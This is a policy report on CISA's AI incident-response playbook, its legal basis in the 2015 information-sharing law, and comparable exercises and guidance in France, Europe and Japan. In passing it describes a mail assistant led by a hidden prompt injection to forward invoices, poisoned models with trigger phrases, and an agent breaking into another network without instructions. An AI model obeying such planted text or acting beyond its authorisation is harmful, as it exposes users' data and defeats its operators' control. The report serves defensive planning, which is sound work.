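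"Enhanced coordination" begins when CISA judges from the shared information that an event needs joint defensive action. Several partners may then work simultaneously on finding and notifying victims, sharing ways to detect the attack, disrupting the computers the attacker uses, or publishing a warning. CISA's fact sheet gives no threshold for this step, such as a number of victims, and no deadline for the agency's reply. A small company that reports an attack therefore can't tell in advance whether it will get only an acknowledgment or help from analysts.

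The playbook's case studies of Clearview AI and PyTorch help show the two levels of coordination. Clearview AI sells facial recognition software. In 2020 a security researcher found that outsiders could register for an account on the server where the company kept its code, along with passwords and the keys to its cloud storage. The mistake was serious but confined to one company, which could correct the setting and change the keys itself. Routine sharing would be enough to warn other AI developers to check their own servers.

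PyTorch is a free software library that many developers use to build and train models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public collection of Python software, with the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version needed. For several days, people who installed that version on Linux received the malicious package, which copied files and login keys from their computers and sent them to the attacker. The victims did not know about each other. PyTorch's developers could warn users, the operators of the public collection could remove the package, and other companies could block the address that received the stolen data. An event like this needs enhanced coordination because each organisation controls only part of the response.

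All of these attacks took place before CISA wrote the playbook, so the case studies illustrate how the process might work but are not evidence that it does. They are also fairly easy cases, because in each one somebody found a definite flaw that the people responsible could fix within days. The poisoned filter in CISA's own exercise was harder to repair than any of these flaws.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

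A company's lawyers will want to know what could happen if a report to CISA became public or reached a regulator. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reassure them. That law protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or a weakness, such as a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. In the first exercise, the trigger phrase would have been an indicator, and a rule for finding the phrase in stored mail would have been a defensive measure.

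The company may share the information only for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat. In the clerk's case, the company could share the fake login page's address but would normally remove her name. It may be able to include her email address if the intruder used her account to send fake emails to other firms. Those firms may need the exact address to recognise the messages, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024).

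If the company meets these conditions, the law shields it from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and the company keeps trade secret protection and any legal privilege. Federal and state agencies may not use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. The law also exempts the sharing from antitrust law, so two rival vendors of mail filters can exchange a trigger phrase without fear that a court will treat it as collusion.

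A company's protection from lawsuits depends on how it shares an indicator. The playbook's two main routes, email to CISA and CISA's web form, qualify, as does the Department of Homeland Security's automated system for exchanging indicators. A private company that sends an indicator only to the FBI generally loses this protection but keeps the others, even if the FBI forwards the message to CISA at once. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice describe exceptions for conversations with a company's own regulator and for follow-up discussions of an indicator it has already shared through an approved route. Because the FBI helped write the playbook and joined the first exercise, a company could easily assume that telling any of the participating agencies would have the same legal effect.

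The law does not cover much of what responders collect. The two departments warn that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive are unlikely to qualify, and that the same limits apply to bulk network logs. The company has to extract the indicators and send only those. Activity that the system's owner has authorised is not a cybersecurity threat, even if it causes trouble, and neither is a simple breach of a consumer product's terms of service. Persuading a chatbot to write a rude poem that its developer forbids is probably only a breach of those terms, but persuading it to reveal another customer's data is more than that.

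The limit on bulk sharing is a particular problem for AI incidents. If an assistant has forwarded invoices to a stranger, the best evidence is the text it read beforehand. Once the company has found the hidden instruction in that text, it can send that line to CISA with full protection. But a company that hasn't found the cause and wants help may need to hand over thousands of emails and prompts, most of them unrelated to the attack, and the law gives it less protection for doing so.

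For similar reasons, completing the incident checklist does not guarantee that the law protects every answer. CISA states that AI-related information is protected only to the extent that it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. An adversarial prompt should qualify. The name and version of a model probably do if they are necessary to identify the weakness. An estimate of lost revenue is more doubtful, although the legal definition of an indicator includes the harm an incident causes. Sharing other information is not automatically illegal, and different laws may protect it, but a careful lawyer would want to go through the checklist item by item, which takes time when CISA wants reports early.

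A report to CISA under the law also doesn't satisfy any duty to notify a regulator, so a bank might have to report the same incident twice, in different terms and by different deadlines. The law's protections lapsed in autumn 2025 before Congress briefly revived them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They are now due to expire on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

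### AI safety as an excluded subject

CISA excluded fairness, ethics and AI safety from the playbook's scope, giving "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment" as examples of safety issues. CISA says organisations should deal promptly with dangers to life or property under their own procedures, but does not specify in the disclaimer which authority to call.

There are good reasons for the playbook's narrow scope. The 2015 law protects information about cybersecurity threats, so it would not normally cover a report that a chatbot had given dangerous medical advice without any attack. If CISA had invited such reports through the same email address and checklist, some companies would have sent them believing the law covered them. CISA also wrote the playbook for security staff, who know how to trace an intruder but are usually the wrong people to judge whether a drug dose is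 harmful or a loan decision unfair. Covering all these subjects would have required more agencies and more time, and 33 pages is already a lot to read during an emergency.

But security and safety problems often occur together in critical infrastructure. If an attacker tampers with an AI system that helps a hospital calculate doses, the loss of integrity makes it an AI cybersecurity incident under CISA's definition, and it also puts lives at risk. The security team can use the playbook to report the altered model while the doctors follow the hospital's own procedure for protecting patients, but the disclaimer doesn't connect the two. The security team might keep the model running to preserve evidence when the doctors need it off, or the doctors might restore an old version and erase evidence that CISA wants. CISA cares about attacks on hospitals and water systems largely because people can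 get hurt, so it is odd to leave that risk to a separate process.

The incident checklist has the same gap. It includes the category and severity of harm, but its example categories are financial and reputational. A reporter could write "two patients received the wrong dose" in that field, and CISA would surely act on it, but the checklist does not prompt reporters to include such harm.

The exclusion also makes it harder to spot attacks that first look like accidents. A poisoned model and a badly trained one can produce the same wrong answers. If security staff hear only about events already identified as attacks, they may miss a pattern in the complaints that went to a safety team. CISA accepts unconfirmed reports of suspicious activity, so a company can report a doubtful case, but only if it already suspects an attacker.

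On balance, CISA was right to keep general safety complaints out of a system built around a cybersecurity law. But it could have added a short instruction for incidents that involve both safety and security, such as telling the security team to get agreement from whoever is responsible for safety before shutting down or restoring a system. The exercises would have been a good place to test this, because the players already had to discuss shutting down Spam-A-Less.

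Two items on the incident checklist bear on AI systems that take actions. One covers any "agentic, copilot, or third-party platforms in use", and the other is a list of outside systems the model may have had direct access to. These would help with the case of the mail assistant and the invoices. Once CISA knew the assistant could also reach the company's payment system and customer database, it could advise the company to check both, and could warn the bank at the other end. But the company has to supply the list, and many companies do not keep an up-to-date record of everything their AI tools can reach.

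## What became of the playbook in the United States

CISA published the playbook six days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency and planned to update it as AI systems and the attacks on them changed. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA still wrote on its exercises page that it "will incorporate lessons learned" into a playbook, as if it had not published one yet. The page listed only the two exercises of 2024. CISA had publicised both, so it would probably have listed a third if it had held one by then.

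It is unclear whether CISA has revised the playbook or run another AI exercise since, or whether a real incident has ever been handled using it. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that none has, because the public can't obtain legally protected reports through freedom of information requests, and a strict Traffic Light Protocol label can keep even a successful response within a small group.

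Soon after publication, a former official of the Department of Homeland Security and Cyber Command argued in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that trust would be key to making the playbook work. Santos of Cisco had made much the same point after the June exercise. Over the next two years, trust became harder to build because CISA had fewer staff to work with companies, and companies were less sure they were legally protected when they talked to the agency.

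### Fewer staff and fewer protected meetings

CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. In October 2026 the agency promised deeper partnerships in a new strategic plan, and Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described it as still recovering from major workforce cuts. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that CISA was sending out fewer alerts and blamed lower "staffing and dollars" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He was talking about alerts in general, not AI, but CISA has to handle both.

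The playbook also depends on analysts at CISA, who have to check and combine reports before partners can use them. A company that spends an afternoon on the checklist and hears nothing useful back has little reason to fill it out again.

Companies also lost a forum where they could talk privately with officials. Federal law generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public, and few companies would describe a weakness in a power station at an open meeting. The Department of Homeland Security had therefore created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from this rule. The department ended the council in a notice dated 12 March 2025, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Smart Cities Dive called the decision abrupt and reported that it had frustrated and alarmed infrastructure operators.

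JCDC could continue without CIPAC, because an office in CISA has its own legal authority for joint planning and JCDC members mostly exchange threat data. Revising the playbook is closer to giving advice, since companies would be telling the government how its procedures should work. A cautious lawyer might well have kept a client out of those discussions while the exemption was gone.

The department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in a notice due for publication on 1 July 2026, nearly 16 months after it ended CIPAC. CISA manages the new body and appoints its members from industry, trade associations, and state and local governments. CyberScoop reported that key meetings would be exempt from public transparency laws. One of ANCHOR-CI's four types of council covers threats that cross sectors and would be a natural place to discuss AI incidents. ANCHOR-CI's initial term is two years, according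 to ExecutiveGov, although the Secretary of Homeland Security may extend it.

### Two lapses in the 2015 information-sharing law

The playbook relies on the 2015 information-sharing law to protect companies that report threats, and that law has lapsed twice. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of the lapses from CISA's guidance.

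| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

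The third extension was part of a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Congress has tied the law to its budget disputes, and a company planning a long-term arrangement with CISA can't rely on it for more than a few months.

The think tank CNAS wrote in *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) that companies had no legal protection for sharing threat information during the first lapse. But Wiley Connect, a law firm's publication, reported in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that the renewal President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 was retroactive to the original expiry date. A company that sent CISA a trigger phrase in October 2025 therefore seems to have regained its protection four months later, though its lawyers had to decide whether to send the phrase without knowing what Congress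 would do.

The effect on sharing may have been small. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That matters especially for AI, because JCDC.AI was trying to bring in companies with less experience of sharing than the banks had.

Industry groups are more alarmed. On 1 November 2026, 35 of them asked Congress to renew the law for ten years, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed and that defenders need legal certainty to keep up. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House had included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill but the Senate had not. The groups are right that legal uncertainty can slow a decision to share, though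 Daniel's account suggests that companies experienced in sharing mostly continued.

The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any long renewal to include a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The administration's senior cyber officials want a straightforward extension. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, but the law is due to expire before then.

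Renewing the law would not settle how well it fits AI. On 20 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts GAO consulted considered uncertainty over liability a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. GAO also noted that the law predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats hard to report. It listed long-term liability protection among 16 policy options.

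Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Each question may look like ordinary use, and nobody breaks into the developer's systems. Without a new definition, the developer might have trouble showing that this is a cybersecurity threat under the law and not just a breach of its terms of service.

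Congress also passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the implementing rule, and the White House has been reviewing the text since 1 October 2026. Until the rule takes effect, CISA has to rely largely on voluntary reports, the kind that companies are most likely to withhold when the legal position is unclear.

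### The AI Action Plan and the missing AI centre

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of the plan concerned winning a technological race with other countries, but it also included several recommendations on AI security. One was for the Department of Homeland Security to give companies guidance on fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The administration also wanted CISA to add AI to its playbooks for incidents on federal agencies' own networks, and wanted agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers during an incident. Those playbooks are separate from the one JCDC had produced six months earlier.

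The largest request was for a new information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) devoted to AI. An ISAC collects threat reports from its members, analyses them and passes warnings on. Most serve a single sector, such as finance, and the AI centre would have been the first not tied to any sector. The administration gave the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

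On 3 February 2026, more than six months later, Nick Andersen of CISA described the centre's status as an "ongoing policy dialogue". He told reporters he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). At the same event, he said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

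Some of the delay may reflect disagreement about whether anyone needs the centre. IT-ISAC, the IT sector's own centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that companies should use the bodies they already have. A bank knows and trusts the people at its sector's centre, and a new organisation would have to earn that trust while competing for the same few analysts. But if a bank, a hospital and a utility all used the same poisoned model, each would report odd behaviour to a different centre, and none of the centres would see the pattern unless they shared their reports. CISA had set up JCDC.AI partly to connect such reports, and giving it enough staff might have been quicker than founding another body.

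In July 2026 the White House set up a different group, which brings together AI developers, including makers of open models, and providers of essential services. Its members share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have discovered, to avoid duplicating each other's work. Trump had ordered the Treasury, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director to create it, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report. CISA was not on that list. The group handles flaws that AI finds in other software, so a company whose own model had been poisoned would still need to report it elsewhere.

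CISA was also missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force that autumn. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. This seems a fair concern, because CISA already knows those operators, and the second exercise had brought some of them together with AI companies. CISA still had a part in AI policy, and in October 2026 it joined NIST and the National Security Agency in publishing key practices for incidents caused by AI agents, though these address a different problem from the one in the playbook.

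### The national plan and its severity scale

The playbook covers how to report an attack on AI and coordinate with CISA, but a very serious attack would involve much more of the government. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, sets out how federal agencies would divide that work. CISA released a draft update in December 2024, the month before the playbook, and took public comments until 14 February 2025. In late 2026, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) still described the update as a draft.

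Under the draft, the FBI would lead the investigation and try to stop the attacker. CISA would give technical help to the victims, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information about the threat. A temporary body called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would manage the federal effort. Officials use a six-level scale to judge how serious an incident is.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
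|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have severe consequences |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives |

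The scale rates incidents by their consequences, whatever the technical cause. A tampered model that shuts down a water plant would get the same rating as an ordinary computer virus that did so. This is useful in an AI incident because officials can begin to coordinate before anyone knows what went wrong with the model.

The rating scale is harder to use early in an incident. In CISA's first exercise, the phishing alert on Day 1 would have been at level 0. The rating should have risen once the players learned that somebody had poisoned the filter, but the size of the increase depended on who else used it. If the filter's customers included hospitals and banks, level 3 might have been right. Only the vendor would know that, and it might not want to share its customer list. An AI incident may therefore be rated low in its first days only because nobody has asked the vendor who else uses the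 product.

CISA could have used this scale to set a threshold for starting enhanced coordination, which the playbook lacks. For example, it could have promised companies a joint response to any AI incident at level 2 or above. Companies would then have had some idea of what reporting an incident would lead to.

In November 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on guidance for CISA's own staff. The guidance appears to be a memo that Andersen, by then the acting director, sent to agency leaders on 2 November. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) described the memo in more detail. It is more a statement of priorities for the 2027 fiscal year than a response plan, and it lists the information CISA needs to achieve those priorities. Military planners use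 similar lists of the questions a commander most needs answered.

One of Andersen's aims is to understand risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure. If CISA did this for AI, it could find out in advance which utilities and hospitals rely on the same model or cloud provider. Officials could then rate an incident much faster than if they had to ask the vendor for its customer list during a crisis.

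### Guides from outside CISA

Meanwhile, organisations outside CISA wrote guides to containing and repairing a damaged AI system, which the playbook mostly leaves out. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes several large AI developers, published an AI incident response framework in late 2025. It adapts NIST's incident-response cycle to AI and provides procedures for particular attacks, such as prompt injection or poisoning the documents a model retrieves. It also covers which records to keep, including the prompts a model received and the tools it used. In the case of the mail assistant that forwarded invoices, those records would let an investigator find the hidden instruction. The framework suits security teams well, but like CISA's playbook it is mostly about attackers.

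In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, started from a broader definition of an AI incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines one as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not there is an attacker. The definition came out of several years' work, which began in 2021 when In-Q-Tel and the firm BNH.AI analysed 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. They found that 95% of the incidents were unintentional.

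That leaves only eight or nine incidents with an attacker, and CISA's playbook would exclude nearly all the others. The share of attacks among AI incidents today could be a good deal higher than 5%, though. The analysts used incidents reported in the media, and journalists can find out about a discriminatory hiring tool more easily than about a poisoned model that its owner has kept secret. The sample also ends before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, so it contains little or nothing on prompt injection. Even so, the share of attacks would have to rise enormously before accidents became a small part of the total.

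In-Q-Tel published its guidebook in 2024, within a few months of CISA's exercises. Its most useful recommendation is that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. Brennen explains that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and that people have to do something with the system in the meantime. With such a plan, the players in CISA's first exercise would have known how to handle mail without Spam-A-Less.

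Brennen also lists nine topics for an organisation's AI incident policy. Some are familiar from ordinary incident response, such as who makes decisions and who speaks to the public. Others are harder for AI, such as how to reproduce and verify an incident when the same prompt can produce different answers. Another is when to watch a suspicious system and when to stop it. Watching may reveal the cause, but it also gives the system time to do more harm, and CISA's playbook has no advice on that choice.

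In-Q-Tel runs a tabletop exercise to go with the guidebook. It takes 60 minutes, a quarter of the length of CISA's first exercise. In one scenario, officials are using a tool that detects faked videos to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences when a data scientist finds bias in the tool. The players have to decide whether to trust the tool, whom to warn, and how to explain their doubts to people who want a yes or no. The scenario has no culprit and no stolen data. An hour is long enough to debate these decisions but too short to follow an incident through nine weeks. The shorter exercise is practical for organisations that could not spare their senior staff for half a day.

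### Whether exercises improve real responses

All of this work rests on the assumption that people who discuss an incident will handle a real one better. The best reason to believe this is that exercises often reveal definite mistakes in a plan, which the organisation can then correct. In *Train as you fight*, a commentary in CyberScoop, West and Gologorsky (2026) report that their own exercises revealed that the written procedure for reporting and collaboration had left out people inside and outside the team who needed to be involved.

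Finding a mistake in a plan does not prove that a response improved. To show that, researchers would need to compare organisations that had held exercises with similar ones that had not, and measure how quickly each detected and contained a real or simulated attack. The organisations would need to be similar because a company that makes time for exercises probably also spends more on monitoring software and experienced staff. CISA did not design its AI exercises to answer this question, and they had no comparison group.

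CISA has better evidence on how organisations behave under attack, because it also sends its own staff to break into networks with the owner's consent. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reported on two of these tests in August 2026. CISA's team got into both organisations' networks. The water facility quickly detected the intrusion, isolated it and stopped it from spreading. The government organisation had security alerts but did not act on them.

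Two organisations are too few to compare sectors, and the tests don't show whether either had held tabletop exercises. They do show the main weakness of a discussion, which is that the facilitator tells players about each important event, while an analyst at work has to pick it out from many other things on the screen. Nobody on the government team acted on the alerts in the test, but if a facilitator had told them about an alert, somebody would surely have said they would investigate it.

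West and Gologorsky want government teams to practise more like armies, under pressure and against unfamiliar tactics. They argue that checklists and response plans are important but that leaders can't know how prepared a team is without realistic training. They don't think this training needs an exact copy of the organisation's network, since analysts should be able to work with whatever tools they have. To show how progress could be tracked, they imagine an analyst who completes a technical lab in four hours with 50% accuracy on the first day, and a comparable lab in three hours with 75% accuracy on day 25.

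Their case for hands-on practice is persuasive where the task is detection or repair, but they did not test it in a study. Their figures are invented to illustrate a method, and even real ones would show only that the analyst had become better at labs. A tabletop could have found the gap in their own procedures just as well, along with several of the problems they list, such as an outdated contact list. An organisation might sensibly use an inexpensive discussion to correct its plan, then a live drill to see whether people can carry it out.

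Government and industry also need to know whether they can act together, which no company can find out alone. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argued that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. She wanted agencies and infrastructure operators to share criteria for exercises. With common criteria, CISA could have learned more from its two AI exercises by giving the September players some of the same tasks as the June players and comparing the results.

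CISA could also test its own part of the playbook fairly cheaply. A JCDC partner could send a practice report about a poisoned model without telling the analysts on duty beforehand, and an evaluator could time how long the other partners took to receive a usable warning.

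## Exercises and guidance in allied governments

Britain and Australia helped write the 2025 playbook, and several allied governments have since held exercises or published guidance. In a French exercise in February 2025, attackers compromised an AI system through its suppliers. In three later exercises for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, criminals used an AI model to attack other systems. Japan's guidance also covers AI that misbehaves without an attacker, and in October 2026 Britain began planning for such incidents.

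The response to an incident depends on the role AI played in it. If hackers use AI to write better phishing messages, the victim may face more intrusions, but its security team can still look for an intruder in the usual way. If the organisation's own AI system has gone wrong, the team has to investigate and perhaps switch off something it doesn't fully understand. CISA's published scenario was about a compromised AI system, so the French exercise of February 2025 and the Japanese guidance are closer to it than the exercises about criminals with AI tools.

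| Event or document | Role of AI | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| France, Cyber Humanum Est, 27 to 29 January 2025 | Probably a tool for attackers | A press notice |
| France, summit exercise, 11 February 2025 | Target of an attack | Lessons, a summary of players' answers and an exercise kit |
| Canada, workshop, 26 March 2025 | National security effects of advanced AI in general | A report by the think tank that co-hosted it |
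| Japan, guidance, 9 January 2026 | Target of an attack or source of the fault | A framework with three short scenarios |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France, report of 1 July 2026 | Tool for criminals | An outline of the scenario, and lessons |
| Britain, measures of 12 October 2026 | Source of the incident | A ministerial statement and a press release |

### France's exercise on the AI supply chain

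ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, held its exercise on 11 February 2025, the second day of an international AI summit in Paris. According to ANSSI's report on the lessons, *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, and another 50 people facilitated or observed. The participants included staff from 70 companies, from start-ups to technology giants. The exercise was about four times as large as CISA's first exercise and twice as large as CISA's second.

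ANSSI organised the exercise because it thought AI specialists and security specialists did not work together enough. It also wanted to spread good practice for dealing with attacks on AI systems and to explore what organisations could share in a serious incident, which had also been one of CISA's objectives. The players considered two ways attackers might compromise an AI supply chain and discussed eleven questions. ANSSI published a summary of their answers, along with an exercise kit in English that any organisation can use.

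One question was how suppliers and customers could share information about flaws in AI models. Suppliers of ordinary software usually send customers a corrected version to install, but this is harder with AI because many customers have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data), and a new version may interfere with their changes. ANSSI's summary of the players' answers, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, includes their alternatives, among them stricter guardrails (controls that block certain inputs or outputs), a temporary replacement for the underlying model, and small adjustments to its numerical settings with instructions for customers. Guardrails are probably the quickest to introduce but, like MathGPT's prompt filter, they leave the flaw in place.

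The French players also noted that the word or phrase that triggers a flaw can be hard to identify. The facilitator told CISA's players the trigger phrase, but in a real incident, a company may have to warn its customers about a poisoned model long before anyone knows which word or phrase to search for.

The players also widely agreed that an organisation's first steps after confirming that its AI system has been compromised should be to disconnect it from the internet and leave the power on. Disconnecting it limits the damage, and leaving it running preserves evidence in the computer's working memory, which is lost when the machine shuts down. This is more specific than the containment advice in CISA's playbook. It works best for an organisation that runs the model on its own machines. A company that rents access to a model doesn't control the machines, so it can only cut its own connection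 and ask the supplier to keep the records.

The players wanted the investigation to include data scientists, who know how a model normally behaves, as well as security staff. They said data scientists often can't make use of public security bulletins, which are written for security teams. If a bulletin about a poisoned model reaches only security staff, the data scientist who could retrain the model may never hear of it. The players also thought an organisation's security chief should know in advance what data each AI system can reach and how it connects to other systems, which would make that part of CISA's incident checklist much quicker to fill in.

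ANSSI's position on whether AI needs its own incident response was close to CISA's in 2023. It reported that an AI system is first of all an information system, so normal security practices and existing crisis arrangements apply, with some additions. It also listed loss of control over critical operations as a risk when organisations give AI more autonomy than they can manage, though an attacker started the incident in the exercise.

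ANSSI notes that the recommendations bind neither the participants nor the organisers. Many are general, such as calls for regular audits of suppliers and clear internal communication. Because ANSSI combined the answers, a reader usually can't tell whether a model developer and one of its customers disagreed. CISA, by contrast, has published no answers from its own players. Another government could use the French kit to put the same questions to its companies and compare the results. Kathy Hsu wanted this kind of common standard for American exercises.

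### Exercises about attackers who use AI

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals carried out the attacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had received money and public support from the government.

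In the first half, the cabinet could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run. The cabinet lost its leverage because criminals could switch to the new model, and nobody could recall the copies they had downloaded.

The officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. The six-level American severity scale would have only partly helped, because it suits a single incident whose consequences officials can estimate. The cabinet faced many attacks, each of which might have looked routine on its own. A threshold for this kind of crisis would have to account for the number of attacks and how fast it was growing.

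The cabinet also could not independently judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so it had to rely on the developer's assessment. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and damaging a business it considered a strategic asset. The officials suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to obtain more information from developers. This would work best if governments wrote the disclosure requirements into the contract at the start, before they had a political interest in the company's success.

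Other lessons would also apply to an attack on an AI system. The officials did not know which critical services were most exposed, so they had trouble deciding whom to help first. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. Negotiations with other countries were too slow for the crisis. The officials also had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

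The players in Shamir and colleagues' exercise made political decisions, whereas most of the players in CISA's were technical and operational staff. A government needs to practise both political decisions and technical response, preferably together, because ministers deciding whether to restrict a model depend on facts that security teams collect.

Shortly before the summit, France also held a much more hands-on event, a cyberwarfare exercise in Nancy called Cyber Humanum Est. About 200 students, soldiers and company participants took part from 27 to 29 January 2025. Université de Lorraine's press notice *Cyber Humanum Est* (2025) mentions generative AI in the scenario and describes AI as making cyberattacks worse, so the organisers probably presented it as an attacker's tool.

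Canada's event was broader. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed what the next generation of AI could mean for national security, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Such a workshop can help officials notice a danger early, but participants do not rehearse who would do what in a particular incident.

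### Japan's broader definition of an AI incident

The Japan AI Safety Institute published its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* on 9 January 2026 for executives, security teams and policymakers. The book focuses mainly on whether an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and stop the part that has gone wrong. It has no reporting form or contact list like those in CISA's playbook.

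For ordinary incidents, the institute repeats the American definition, including the phrase "without lawful authority". It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour "deviates from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways" and exceeds the risk that an organisation or society will tolerate. This second definition does not require an attacker, so it can cover dangerous medical advice or an unfair loan decision, both of which CISA excluded from its playbook, as well as an AI agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions.

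The new definition depends on behaviour, so it leaves out the theft of a model file, as CISA's June 2024 scope did. Organisations therefore need both definitions, and the institute is right to keep the older one.

A definition that depends on risk tolerance works well inside one organisation. A shop may accept that its chatbot gives a few wrong answers a day, while a hospital may treat one wrong answer about a drug as an emergency. It would work less well for national reporting, because one company might report a fault that another would not. CISA's definition leaves out far more, but companies are more likely to apply it consistently.

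The institute also warns that people may not realise at first that an incident involves AI. Ordinary monitoring often picks up what looks like a cybersecurity incident, and later analysis points to the AI system. A separate AI response team would not be much help if it waited for someone to call the incident an AI problem, so the usual security team needs to know when to bring in AI specialists.

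### Observability and controllability

The institute assumes that some AI incidents will happen however carefully an organisation tests its systems, so it concentrates on limiting the damage through observability and controllability. Observability is how well staff can monitor an AI system's internal state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour. Staff need observability to detect and analyse an incident, and controllability to contain it and recover.

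The institute combines the two measures into four situations.

| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | Ideal: they find the cause and isolate the faulty part | Limited control: they see the problem but cannot intervene effectively |
| **Staff cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: they can stop the system but not find the cause, so they tend to stop too much | Unmanaged: they can neither find the cause nor contain the effects |

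Spam-A-Less, the mail filter in CISA's first exercise, is a fairly clear case of limited observation. The players could switch it off but could not look up why it had let a message through. By contrast, if a supplier releases a bad update to a model that a bank rents, the bank's staff might see the answers getting worse but have no way to restore the previous version.

The four situations would be useful in a tabletop exercise, because a facilitator could ask players where each of their AI systems belongs and why. They are less useful for measurement, because the institute defines observability and controllability as matters of degree, but the table treats each as a yes-or-no question without setting a threshold. For example, it is unclear which situation applies to a company that records every prompt but not the tools its AI system used.

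### The comparison with NIST's guide

The institute compared the needs of AI systems with NIST's SP 800-61r3 to find out what AI adds to ordinary incident response. It wrongly attributed the old four-phase cycle to this 2025 revision, which had dropped it. The mistake has little effect on the comparison because both versions include detection and containment.

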